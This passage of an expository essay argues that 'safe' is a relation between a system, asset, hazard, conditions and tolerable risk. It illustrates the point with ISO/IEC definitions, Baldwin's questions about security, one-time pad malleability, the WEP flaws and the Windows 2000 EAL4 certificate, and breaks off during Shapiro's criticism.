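# Safe against what? Safety as a relation between a system and a specified hazard

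## What "safe" means and what it leaves unsaid

Safety is protection from harm, but people mean different kinds of protection when they call a bridge, a medicine, a neighbourhood, an investment or a computer program safe. To check such a claim, one has to know who or what is protected, from which danger, in what circumstances, and how much danger remains. "Safe" therefore works much like "distant", which describes a town only in relation to some other place. Because speakers usually leave these details out, "safe" seems to name a property that a thing has by itself, as "heavy" or "green" does.

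### Victims, attackers and guards

Compounds that end in "-safe" name one of the parts that "safe" alone leaves unsaid, which makes the others easier to notice. Fauconnier and Turner (2003) compare three in *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*. "Dolphin-safe" on a can of tuna means that the fishers took measures to avoid harming dolphins. "Shark-safe", said of swimming, means that sharks cannot get at the swimmers. A "child-safe" room contains none of the usual dangers to children. All three compounds have the same grammar, but the first word names the potential victim in "dolphin-safe" and "child-safe" and the potential source of harm in "shark-safe". The role of the thing called safe also varies. A room can injure a child, but the danger to dolphins comes from the fishing rather than the canned tuna.

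The dolphin has other roles in other scenarios. Fauconnier and Turner imagine "dolphin-safe diving," in which dolphins guard divers who are looking for mines. Diving could also be dolphin-safe because the diver copies the way dolphins swim. If dolphins ate goldfish, a dolphin-safe goldfish would be one that dolphins could not eat. The reversed phrase, "safe dolphin," can also mean several things: a dolphin under protection, one that will not hurt anybody, or the one that swims in front to keep the school from running into things.

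On Fauconnier and Turner's account, a listener understands "safe" by combining the situation at hand with a general scenario of danger, which has roles such as victim and source of harm. The listener puts the dolphin in one of these roles and imagines a case in which the harm happens. "Safe" then expresses the difference between the imagined case and the actual one, so the listener has to picture some harm that does not occur in order to understand the word.

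Speakers can call something "safe" without naming the danger because people who share a culture usually assume the same one. A shopper who has heard of dolphins dying in tuna nets needs no explanation of a "dolphin-safe" label. But assumptions differ between people, and a speaker and a listener who have different dangers in mind will both find the sentence clear.

FrameNet, a database that groups English words by the kind of situation they describe, has an entry for being at risk, which PreMOn's *Being_at_risk* (2005) reproduces. The entry has three roles: an asset, a harmful event to which the asset is liable, and a dangerous entity, which a speaker may mention in place of the event ("safe from sharks" for "safe from being bitten"). Words for safety are in the same entry as words for risk because they describe the same scenario with the danger absent or low. *Interaction Theory of Hazard-Target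 System* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar structure from accident research. It holds that there is no hazard without a target, and treats both safety and risk as results of how the two interact.

### The engineers' definition

Misunderstandings of this kind become expensive when a manufacturer prints the word on a box. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission therefore publish a guide for the committees that write safety standards. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, the central terms build on one another:

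- *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- A *hazard* is a potential source of harm.
- *Risk* is the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm.
- *Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, in the light of society's current values.
- *Safety* is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

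Software engineers need a notion of harm that covers more than injury and physical damage, since a stolen password causes neither. This wider notion includes damage to anything that someone values. An *asset* is the person or thing that needs protection.

The meaning of "safe" depends mostly on the last definition in the list. It allows some risk, and ISO/IEC state explicitly that every product carries some. It also ties safety to a standard outside the product. ISO/IEC say the tolerable level of risk may depend on society's values, the demands a product has to meet and cost effectiveness, among other things, and they want committees to review the level when technology or knowledge improves. A heater that passed as safe forty years ago can therefore fail today even if the heater itself hasn't changed. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) report in *Assurance of System Safety* that British and Australian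 regulation treats a risk as tolerable once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

In Clause 4 of the guide, ISO/IEC observe that members of the public often misunderstand "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm. They advise writers of standards to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives wherever these add no useful information, because readers tend to take them as an assurance that no risk exists. They recommend stating the objective instead, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant floor-covering".

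"Slip resistant" is a much better replacement than "protective" because it names a hazard. "Protective" removes the false assurance, which was ISO/IEC's stated worry, but it still doesn't specify the danger, and a falling brick, a fall from a bicycle and a welding arc require quite different headgear.

Clause 4 is also in some tension with the definition of safety. Suppose a toy's paint is poisonous but nobody knows it yet. The risk to children is well above what they or their parents would accept, so the toy is unsafe by the definition. By clause 4 it may still count as safe, because nobody has recognized the hazard. One can keep both by reading the definition as saying what safety is and clause 4 as saying what a manufacturer can honestly vouch for. The distinction matters whenever a product passes every test and later does harm in a way nobody had tested for.

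### Wolfers's complaint about national security

Scholars of international politics had the same problem with the word "security". In a 1952 essay on national security as an "ambiguous symbol", Arnold Wolfers warned that using the phrase without specifications allowed more confusion than was acceptable in political advice or scholarship. Baldwin (1997) developed this point in *The concept of security* by working out what the specifications should be.

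Wolfers described security as "the absence of threats to acquired values". Baldwin changes this to a low probability of damage to acquired values, because people can become more secure even when the threat remains. For example, a government that adopts a building code makes its citizens more secure against earthquakes without making earthquakes rarer.

He then puts seven questions to anyone who uses the word: security for whom, for which values, how much, from what threats, by what means, at what cost, and over what period. He thinks the first two are enough to define the concept. The rest allow people to compare one policy with another. He illustrates the question about threats with home security systems, which are usually directed at burglars. To illustrate the question about period, he notes that a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect a householder from the neighbours for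 now, but making friends with them may be preferable over a longer period.

Baldwin argues that security comes in degrees. He points out that people commonly speak of more and less security, and that complete security is unattainable, so nobody can avoid asking how much is enough. He is responding to people who treat security as absolute, such as the American general Jacob Devers, who held that a half-secure nation is not secure at all, and the international relations scholar Barry Buzan, who holds that the word itself implies an absolute condition. Baldwin's answer seems right, and it holds for safety as well. If "safe" were absolute, nothing would ever have been safe, and we would need another word for the difference between a good parachute and a bad one.

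Baldwin says a speaker obviously need not answer all seven questions every time. For most purposes, he asks for some indication of how much security someone seeks, for which values of which actors, and with respect to which threats. He also warns against defining security too broadly. If national security covers threats to everything a state values, the term becomes almost a synonym for national welfare and is nearly useless for telling one objective from another. A safety claim that covers every danger has the same defect.

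### A safety claim in five parts

The linguists' roles, the engineers' definitions and Baldwin's questions overlap enough to fit into one statement. A complete *safety claim* names a system S, an asset A, a hazard H, the conditions C and a tolerable level of risk t. It has this form:

**System S is safe for asset A against hazard H under conditions C at level t when R(S, A, H, C) ≤ t.**

R is the risk from that hazard that the system leaves the asset facing in those conditions. The conditions include what people use the system for, its surroundings, who handles it and the length of time in question. Baldwin's "for whom" and "for which values" together specify A. His threats are H, his "how much" is t, his time period is part of C, and his means are the system itself. Cost has no letter, but it matters when somebody decides how low to set t or chooses between two systems that both meet it.

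ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into three factors: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. They leave open how to combine probability with severity. The simplest way is to multiply:

**R = e × o × u × s**

Here e is the probability that the asset comes into contact with the hazard, o is the probability that the dangerous event then occurs, u is the probability that nobody averts the harm in time, and s is the severity of the harm.

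A family with a toddler keeps a bottle of children's fever syrup whose cap opens only when pushed and turned at once. The harm is an overdose that needs hospital treatment, and each overdose counts as one unit, so s = 1. The figures are invented. Each year there is a 1 in 5 chance that the toddler gets hold of the bottle, a 1 in 100 chance that the toddler then opens it and drinks, and a 1 in 2 chance that no adult steps in soon enough. The risk is 1/5 × 1/100 × 1/2, or one overdose in 1,000 years. If the tolerable level is one in 500 years, the bottle is safe for the toddler against this hazard. The table changes one term at a time.

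| What changes | Risk per year | Tolerable level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | Safe |
| System: an ordinary screw cap, which the toddler opens half the time | 1 in 20 | 1 in 500 | Not safe |
| Asset: a seven-year-old, who opens the push-and-turn cap one time in 5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | Not safe |
| Hazard: each parent gives the toddler a dose without telling the other | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | Not safe |
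| Conditions: someone left the cap loose, and the toddler opens it two times in 5 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 500 | Not safe |
| Level: the family accepts only one overdose in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Not safe |

People overlook the row with the two parents. The bottle, the child and the injury are all the same, but the cap makes no difference because an adult has taken it off. Under the formula, a low R for one hazard does not imply a low R for another, so someone has to estimate each one separately. Without another estimate, we can infer only that something safe at one standard, such as one in 500, is also safe against the same hazard at any laxer standard.

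Risks also add up, so a product with ten hazards, each just within its limit, may expose its owner to nearly ten times the risk that any single limit allows. ISO/IEC's procedure is to identify the likely users, the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then go through the hazards one at a time. That is the right order for finding hazards, but a family that cares about overdoses from any cause will also want a limit on the total risk of overdose.

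Sometimes a measure against one hazard makes another worse. A grandfather with stiff fingers may miss doses if his heart tablets have the same cap, or he may leave the cap loose, so that a toddler can open the bottle. A risk that a protective measure creates or increases is a *countervailing risk*. ISO/IEC ask drafters of standards to take care that reducing one risk does not result in another intolerable one. They also rank design changes that remove the hazard first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last, since guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. A cap is a guard, so a bottle too small to hold a harmful dose would be the better solution, and it would not need a cap that is hard to open.

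"S is safe" is almost certainly false if it means that R stays within t for every asset and every hazard under all conditions, a reading that ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. If R only has to stay within t for at least one combination, practically everything is safe, including a hand grenade. The useful meanings lie between these two, and a listener has to supply the missing terms to find one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has also examined what it is to be safe against something. Programmers who quarrel over whether a language is "safe" often have different hazards in mind.

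R measures consequences in the world, which separates safety from reliability. A reliable system does what its specification requires. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, points out that a reliable system can be unsafe if its specification is wrong, and that an unreliable system can be safe. His example of the second case, taken from the software engineer Nancy Leveson, is a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor when certain measurements exceed their limits. A naive version first marks every measurement as normal and then checks each one. If it stalls halfway, it may miss a measurement that should have shut down the reactor. The better version first marks every measurement as over the limit and clears each one only after checking it. If this version stalls, it may shut down the reactor unnecessarily, which is unreliable but harms no one.

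Weapons show clearly that safety depends on which assets are being protected. Rushby explains that safety engineers define an accident as an *unplanned* event that causes loss, because many of them work on systems whose purpose is to kill people and destroy things. A missile counts as safe if it does not go off in storage or damage the vehicle that launches it. The assets here include the missile's crew but not the people it is fired at.

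A *safety requirement* is a condition a system must meet to keep the risk from a named hazard tolerable. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Gleirscher and Kugele give "System *S* is free of hazard *H*" as a typical claim for a safety case to establish. That claim covers two of the five parts, the system and the hazard. Gleirscher and Kugele also tie the argument to a specific operational environment, which adds the conditions, but a reader still has to work out who might get hurt and how much risk remains.

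### Accident, attack and the direction of harm

English has two words, "safety" and "security", where many languages have one. The information-systems scholar Sarah Spiekermann lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. Chinese *anquan* also covers both meanings, and Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), argues that this causes trouble for engineers. A reviewer who reads about an *anquan* problem in a review document cannot tell whether to ask for failure rates or for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word that suggests guarding, for security. He illustrates the difference with the British government's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused its work on national security and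 criminal misuse.

Safety can be distinguished from security by intent or by the direction of the harm. On the first test, safety concerns accidents and security concerns *threats*, here meaning hazards that someone causes on purpose. (Baldwin uses "threat" more widely, to include floods and epidemics.) Paul (2015), in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, notes that safety engineering has traditionally left out malevolent behaviour, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged industrial equipment, changed this. Zhao takes the second test from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. On this test, safety is about the harm a system may do to its environment, and security is about the harm the environment may do to the system. Zhao adds that this is not a complete definition.

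The two tests, intent and direction of harm, usually agree. Both classify a heater that sets fire to the curtains as a safety problem and a thief who copies a company's files as a security problem. They disagree when an attacker uses a system to hurt people. If someone disables a train's brakes by breaking into its computers, the problem is one of security by intent but safety by direction of harm. Zhao describes a subtler example, in which the safety case for an automated vehicle lists a countermeasure for every dangerous scenario its engineers identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and alters a threshold in the software that perceives the road. The list may have been complete for accidents, but the safety claim still fails because its conditions included an unstated assumption that nobody would tamper with the software.

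The tests also give different results for a flood that ruins a room full of servers. Nobody intended the flood, but the environment harmed the system, so neither word fits well.

In 1992, Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson drew the line between safety and security differently. In the definitions that Gleirscher and Kugele quote, a service is safety-critical if its behaviour could be enough to cause "absolute harm" to resources for which its operator is responsible. It is security-critical if it could cause "relative harm" but never absolute harm. On a natural reading, a death is an absolute harm, while leaking a company's price list to a competitor is a relative one, bad because of the advantage the competitor gains. These definitions don't depend on intent, and they make the two categories exclusive. A drug pump that an attacker could use to kill a patient is therefore safety-critical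 and not security-critical, even though keeping the attacker out is security work. At the other extreme, a definition that arose in the American defence industry after the Second World War counts any loss as a safety matter, whatever its cause, which makes security part of safety.

Safety and security share the same structure, so the choice of boundary between them matters less than it may seem. Gleirscher and Kugele unify the definitions as the protection of an asset from an undesired event caused by an agent. For safety, the asset is a person, an animal or the environment, the event is an injury, and the agent is the system. For security, the asset may be information, the event unauthorized access or influence, and the agent an attacker. The five-part claim fits both, so a security claim is a safety claim whose hazard is a threat.

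An attacker makes R harder to interpret. *The Notion of Security Risk* argues against applying the safety engineer's formula to security at all, on the ground that probability is misplaced there. The objection has force because past frequencies are a poor guide to what attackers will decide to do. Engineers can measure how often worn bearings fail, but a flaw in a program may do no harm for ten years and then do harm every day once somebody finds it and decides to use it. Security engineers therefore usually begin with a *threat model*, a statement of what they assume attackers want, know and can do. The threat model belongs to the conditions in the five-part claim. R then expresses how much damage such an attacker could do, or how likely the attacker is to succeed, and nobody needs to guess how often one will appear. However, the claim no longer applies when a better-equipped attacker arrives.

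Protecting a system against one kind of harm does not necessarily protect it against another. In *"Security Risk" and Probability*, Ladkin (2017) answers a colleague who asked how software could be safe but not secure. He describes a small program with two unrelated parts that run in parallel. One is a safety function, which he stipulates to be perfect and invulnerable, and the other publishes private data on a website when someone presses a key. The program is not secure because it exposes private data, even though it injures nobody.

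"Secure", like "safe", leaves the hazard unspecified. Ladkin judges his program by the usual criteria of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which correspond to three hazards: someone might read the data without permission, alter them, or keep rightful users from reaching them. Rushby observed in the early 1990s that researchers had concentrated on disclosure more than integrity, even though integrity was arguably more important in some applications.

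## The one-time pad: secret but open to alteration

The one-time pad is a cipher that perfectly hides a message from anyone who intercepts it but does not stop them from altering it. Cryptographers can prove both properties, and the system, the message and the conditions stay fixed while the hazard changes from disclosure to alteration. This makes the pad an unusually clean test of the five-part claim.

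### How the pad hides a message

The sender and receiver first agree on a key, a string of random bits as long as the message. Nobody else knows it, and they use it only once. The sender combines the message with the key by *exclusive or* (XOR, written ⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the *ciphertext*, which the sender transmits. XORing with the same string twice changes nothing, so the receiver recovers the message by XORing the ciphertext with the key:

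**c = m ⊕ k and m = c ⊕ k**

Computers commonly store a character as a byte, or eight bits, which programmers write as two hexadecimal digits after "0x". The character "1" is 0x31. If the key byte is 0x5A, the sender transmits 0x6B:

| | Byte | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Message, "1" | 0x31 | 0011 0001 |
| Key | 0x5A | 0101 1010 |
| Ciphertext | 0x6B | 0110 1011 |

The proof that an eavesdropper learns nothing from 0x6B goes back to Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). For each character the sender might have written, exactly one key byte produces 0x6B, such as 0x5A for "1" and 0x52 for "9". The sender chose the key at random from 256 possible bytes, so the chance of getting 0x6B was 1 in 256 for every character.

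Suppose the eavesdropper already believed that the character was "1" with probability 0.7 and "9" with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "1" after seeing the ciphertext is

**(0.7 × 1/256) / (0.7 × 1/256 + 0.3 × 1/256) = 0.7**

Seeing the ciphertext hasn't changed what the eavesdropper believes about the message. The same calculation works for a message of n bits, with 1/2ⁿ in place of 1/256. A faster computer doesn't help. An eavesdropper who tries every key on a seven-character ciphertext gets every possible seven-character message, including "PAY 100", "PAY 900" and "SELL IT", and can't tell which one the sender wrote, only how long it is.

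The proof holds only if there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages and no key is reused. Fuller and Peng (2016), in *Lecture 6*, consider a cipher with fewer keys than messages. An attacker can try every key on the ciphertext and rule out any message that none of them produces. Using a key twice also breaks secrecy, because XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages, from which a codebreaker can often work out both.

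### Changing 100 to 900

Now suppose a customer sends "PAY 100" to a bank, and an attacker controls the line between them. The attacker knows the message format and knows that the fifth character is "1". The bytes for "1" and "9" differ by 0x31 ⊕ 0x39 = 0x08, so the attacker XORs the fifth byte of the ciphertext with 0x08, which changes it from 0x6B to 0x63. The bank XORs 0x63 with its key byte, 0x5A, and gets 0x39, the character "9", so it reads the message as "PAY 900".

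The attack works for any key, because XOR allows one to reorder the terms:

**(m ⊕ k) ⊕ d = (m ⊕ d) ⊕ k**

If an attacker XORs the ciphertext with d, the decrypted message is also XORed with d. An attacker who is certain of the "1" could work out that key byte, but doesn't need it to alter the digit. An attacker can even falsify the amount without knowing the old figure or the new one, by XORing the digit's ciphertext byte with 0x01, which always turns one digit into another (0 into 1, 1 into 0, 2 into 3 and so on).

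The one-time pad gives no protection against alteration. Every string of the right length decrypts to some message under every key, so the bank can't tell from the ciphertext that a message has been altered. A clerk might query an odd amount, but that check would be separate from the cipher.

The pad protects against one hazard and not the other even when the conditions are the same. An eavesdropper only listens, while this attacker also rewrites, but we can give one attacker both abilities from the start. That attacker can still alter the message at will, and still learns nothing about the original provided that the bank's reaction to the altered message stays hidden, which matters a great deal in practice.

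### A tag that stops forgery and hides nothing

Some people need protection only against alteration. *Codes Which Detect Deception* (1974) gives the example of a casino whose manager has been under-reporting the slot machines' takings and keeping the difference. The owner proposes to put a device in each machine that encodes the day's takings with a key and punches the result on paper tape, which the manager then mails to the owner. The manager knows the true takings and how the encoding works, and he can change the tape, but he doesn't know the key.

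A one-time pad would be useless here because the manager already knows the takings. He could XOR them with the tape to recover the key, then encode a smaller figure. The owner needs a code in which seeing one figure with its correct encoding doesn't help anyone encode another.

A *one-time authentication tag* is such a code. The sender and receiver choose a prime number p and share two random numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1. To authenticate a message m, which is also a number below p, the sender computes

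**t = a·m + b mod p**

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The sender transmits m and t together. The receiver computes the tag again from the message that arrives and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

With p = 1009, a = 7 and b = 50, the tag for a payment of 100 is 7 × 100 + 50 = 750. An attacker sees the payment and its tag and wants to change the payment to 900. The correct tag for 900 is 7 × 900 + 50 mod 1009, which is 296, but the attacker doesn't know a or b. For each possible a, only one b gives the tag 750 for the original payment, which leaves 1,009 possible pairs of a and b. Each pair gives a different tag for 900, because 1009 is prime and so multiplying a by 800, the difference between the messages, gives a different remainder for every a. All 1,009 tags are therefore equally likely to be right, and the attacker's chance of guessing the correct one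 is 1 in 1,009.

Fuller and Peng prove the general case, that for any two different messages and any two tags, exactly one pair (a, b) fits both. In *Information Theoretic MACs* (2020), Pintore concludes that no forger, even one with unlimited computing power, can succeed with probability greater than 1/p, which is less than one in 10³⁸ for a 128-bit prime. As with the pad, the guarantee covers a single use. Anyone who sees two different messages tagged with the same a and b can solve two equations for the two unknowns and then forge a tag for any message.

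Unlike the one-time pad, the tag provably protects the message against alteration but doesn't keep it secret, since the message is sent unencrypted beside the tag.

The two kinds of protection also require different amounts of key. Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Dodis and Miles (2013), in *One-Time MACs, (XOR)Universal hashing, Weak Keys*, point out that this limit doesn't apply to authentication alone. By their formula, a 168-bit key is enough to tag a message of about a million bits with at most one chance in 2⁶⁴ of forgery. Hiding the same message with a pad would take about a million bits of key. The 168-bit figure is for a single message, however, and Brassard, in *On Computationally Secure Authentication Tags Requiring Short Secret Shared Keys*, observes that the key in Wegman and Carter's scheme has to grow with the number of messages.

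### Security as a goal and an attacker

Dodis and Miles define a safe tag through a game. The attacker chooses a message, receives its tag, and wins by producing a valid tag for a different message. The definition specifies both the attacker's goal and what the attacker can do to reach it.

Cryptographers now define the security of encryption in the same way. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, credit the idea of separating the two parts to Moni Naor. They study public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a matching secret key can decrypt. They consider two goals:

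- *Indistinguishability* is a strong form of secrecy. The attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and should be able to guess which it was hardly better than by tossing a coin.
- *Non-malleability* is resistance to the sort of alteration that turned 100 into 900. Given a ciphertext, the attacker should be unable to produce another whose message has some meaningful relation to the first, such as being larger by one.

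They pair each goal with an attacker's powers. In a *chosen-plaintext attack*, the attacker can obtain the encryption of any message, as everyone can when the encryption key is public. In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, the attacker can also have ciphertexts decrypted. The weaker version allows decryption only before the target ciphertext arrives, as when an intruder can use somebody's computer only over lunch. The stronger, adaptive version also allows it afterwards, for any ciphertext except the target.

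Combining each of the two goals with each of the three attacks gives six definitions. For each pair of definitions, Bellare and colleagues either prove that every scheme meeting one must meet the other or construct a scheme that meets the first but not the second. Under any one of the three attacks, a non-malleable scheme also keeps messages indistinguishable, since anyone who could read a message could use the public key to encrypt a related one. But a proof of indistinguishability doesn't in general establish non-malleability. One of the constructed schemes keeps messages indistinguishable to an attacker with lunchtime access to decryption, but is malleable even for an attacker who has only the public key. The researchers built such schemes for their proofs, so the results don't show how often practical ciphers fail in this way.

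The exception is the adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. Indistinguishability against this attack implies all five other definitions, including non-malleability against the same attack. The pad helps to explain why, although it isn't a public-key scheme. Suppose an attacker wants to read the ciphertext 0x6B and may ask for the decryption of any other. The attacker XORs it with 0x08, submits the result, 0x63, and learns that it decrypts to "9". XORing "9" with 0x08 gives the original message, "1". An attacker who can alter a ciphertext in a predictable way and see the result decrypted can read the original, so a cipher that withstands this attack can't be malleable. Shannon's proof remains correct, but it applies only to an attacker who never sees anything decrypted.

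So protection against one hazard sometimes guarantees protection against another, but someone has to prove that it does. Secrecy guarantees non-malleability only when it holds against the strongest of the three attackers.

Bellare and colleagues concede that this attacker looks artificial, since someone who can have other ciphertexts decrypted could presumably have the one that matters decrypted too. They answer that key-exchange protocols effectively create such a situation. Early Wi-Fi also created it.

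### The flaw in early Wi-Fi

The first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), was meant to prevent eavesdropping, keep outsiders off the network and prevent tampering. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) argued that it failed at all three.

WEP resembled a one-time pad with a generated key. A cipher called RC4 stretched a short secret key and a public 24-bit number into a long *keystream* of random-looking bits, and the sender XORed the message with it. The public number was supposed to give each packet of data a fresh keystream. But a busy access point, the device that connects laptops to the network by radio, would use up all the 24-bit numbers in less than half a day. After that it had to reuse keystreams, so WEP violated even the one-time pad's main condition, that a key is never used twice.

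The designers of WEP had thought about alteration. Before encrypting a message M, the sender appended a checksum c(M), a short number computed from the message, and the receiver rejected any packet whose checksum didn't match. They chose a type called CRC-32, which is good at catching random errors such as those from radio interference. It is no use against somebody who alters a message on purpose, because it has the property that

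**c(M ⊕ d) = c(M) ⊕ c(d)**

An attacker who wants to change M by d therefore XORs the encrypted message with d and the encrypted checksum with c(d). After decryption, the altered message matches its checksum, so the receiver accepts it. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the rest of the message. Lengthening the secret key from 40 bits to 104, as some manufacturers did, makes no difference to this attack.

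Borisov and colleagues then used alteration to defeat secrecy. The access point holds the key and decrypts whatever arrives, so an attacker can change the destination address in an encrypted packet to that of a machine on the internet under the attacker's control. The access point decrypts the packet and forwards it there in readable form. (The attacker also has to correct a second checksum that covers the address, which may take a few guesses.)

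Another attack works without an internet connection. The attacker flips two bits that lie sixteen places apart in an intercepted packet and sends it on. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, the recipient acknowledges a packet only if TCP's own checksum is valid. After the flip, that checksum remains valid exactly when the two original bits differed. An acknowledgement, which the attacker can recognize by its size, therefore reveals one bit of information about the message, and many repetitions reveal nearly all of the message.

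Borisov and colleagues intercepted traffic using ordinary wireless cards with modified drivers. They judged that sending altered packets would be harder and would probably require rewriting a card's internal software, and they based their case for those attacks on how the protocol works. That reasoning is enough to establish the bit-flipping attack, which follows from the equation above.

Their remedy was to replace the checksum with a keyed tag, or *message authentication code*. A better checksum without a key wouldn't have been enough, because an attacker who knows all of one packet can recover its keystream, write a new message and compute the right checksum for it. They also report that Steven Bellovin had already proposed including such a code with every mode of encryption, after similar attacks on another internet protocol.

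*Authenticated encryption* builds this advice into the cipher. In a simple version for a single message, given by Fuller and Peng, the sender encrypts with a one-time pad, computes the tag a·c + b mod p from the ciphertext c, and sends both. The receiver checks the tag and decrypts only if it is correct. The pad provably keeps the message secret, and the tag provably limits a forger's chance of success to 1/p. Practical schemes use short keys for many messages and so rely on the attacker's limited computing power, but programmers using them also don't have to remember to add integrity to a cipher that provides only secrecy. Wi-Fi adopted authenticated encryption with WPA2, a later security standard.

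A receiver who rejects every altered ciphertext also deprives the attacker of their most useful source of help. The attacker can no longer change 0x6B to 0x63 and ask for the decrypted result, because the receiver reveals nothing about what the altered ciphertext would have decrypted to. The attacker can still see how long a message is, or jam the radio so that it never arrives.

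## The Windows 2000 security certificate

A security claim can also fail when the hazard stays the same but the attacker is different. In October 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced that Windows 2000, its operating system for business computers, had earned a certificate at Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4) of the Common Criteria. The Common Criteria is an international scheme in which laboratories check the security claims of computer products. Microsoft said the certificate covered a broader set of "real-world scenarios" than any other operating system's. Nine months later, the company disclosed a critical flaw that let an attacker take over a Windows 2000 machine across a network, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm used that flaw to spread over the internet.

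Both could happen because the evaluators had checked Windows 2000 only for use among cooperative people on a closed network, and only to a certain depth.

### What the evaluators checked

An evaluation begins by specifying the product it covers, called the *target of evaluation*. The target here was three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on eight models of Compaq and Dell computer. The fix repaired a flaw that could give a user extra rights, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The evaluation did not cover e-mail services, web-based applications or firewall functions.

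A *protection profile* is a set of security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls or operating systems. It normally describes the assets that need protection, the threats to them and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. A group of buyers can write one before any product meets it. A *security target* is the corresponding document for one product. It lists the product's security requirements, which may come from a profile, and explains how the product meets them. SAIC, an American contractor, prepared the 121-page *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) for Microsoft, and SAIC's own testing laboratory then evaluated Windows 2000 against it. A third company, the Aerospace Corporation, monitored the work for the government.

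The *evaluation assurance level* runs from EAL1 to EAL7 and measures how thoroughly the evaluators checked the claims. At EAL1 they test whether the product's functions work. At EAL4 they also study its design and search independently for weaknesses, and EAL7 requires formal verification. In the five-part safety claim, the target of evaluation is the system, and the profile and security target supply the asset, the hazard and the conditions. The assurance level measures the evidence for the claim, so it is not one of the five parts.

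A high evaluation level is therefore no use to a buyer who needs a claim other than the one evaluated. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. Shapiro could write a program that very reliably paints it red and get the program certified at EAL4.

The level does set a modest minimum for the ability of the attacker the system must resist. SAIC's document required the evaluators to find that Windows 2000 could resist penetration by someone with "a low attack potential". The laboratory ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations, including a stand-alone workstation and a server that manages a network, and added its own tests where it thought Microsoft's were inadequate.

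### Cooperative users and casual attackers

Windows 2000 had to meet the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the American National Security Agency had derived from Defense Department criteria of 1985. The agency wrote the profile for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security", and stated that it was not for places that need protection against determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers.

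The detailed assumptions are just as mild: authorized users cooperate, administrators are competent and neither careless nor hostile, and the computers are in premises that outsiders can't enter. Another assumption is that every other system the computers communicate with is under the same management and follows the same security policy, which rules out an ordinary internet connection.

The NSA worked from three policies rather than an explicit list of threats: only authorized people may use the system, they may reach only the information they need, and they must be accountable for what they do. SAIC added nine threats, including a hostile program that imitates the login screen to collect passwords, but kept the NSA's assumptions about people and networks. The NSA had asked only for EAL3, so Microsoft's EAL4 meant a more thorough check under the same assumptions.

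NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the American government partnership that ran the scheme, describes the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment". But NIAP adds that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to get around the controls, which is hard to reconcile with the NSA's cooperating users. Perhaps both had in mind a clerk who tries to open the manager's files out of curiosity but wouldn't bring a program written to break into the machine.

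Blaster was outside these conditions, since it came from machines that had nothing to do with the victim's employer, but that isn't a complete excuse. The worm exploited a flaw in the handling of remote procedure calls, which one computer uses to run something on another, and SAIC's document includes the software for such calls in the evaluated product. The evaluators examined and certified a system that contained the flaw. Finding such a flaw takes skill, but once somebody publishes a working attack, almost anyone can use it. An attacker with low potential in October 2002 could therefore have become dangerous by the following August without learning anything about operating systems.

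The scheme allows for flaws discovered later. Microsoft's certificate included an addition called "systematic flaw remediation", which covers the procedure for handling reported flaws and issuing fixes. Microsoft had released a fix for the remote-call flaw weeks before Blaster appeared, but many owners hadn't installed it.

### Shapiro's criticism and a reply

Shapiro, who researched secure operating systems at Johns Hopkins University, published his essay soon after the announcement, and RISKS Digest (2002), a long-running forum on computer failures, ran it that December. He first criticized the profile, translating its conditions into plain advice that begins "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". Few customers could follow that advice, so the certificate covered a way of using Windows that hardly anybody intended. He acknowledged that no more complete profile for operating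 systems was available, and that commercial Unix systems did no better.

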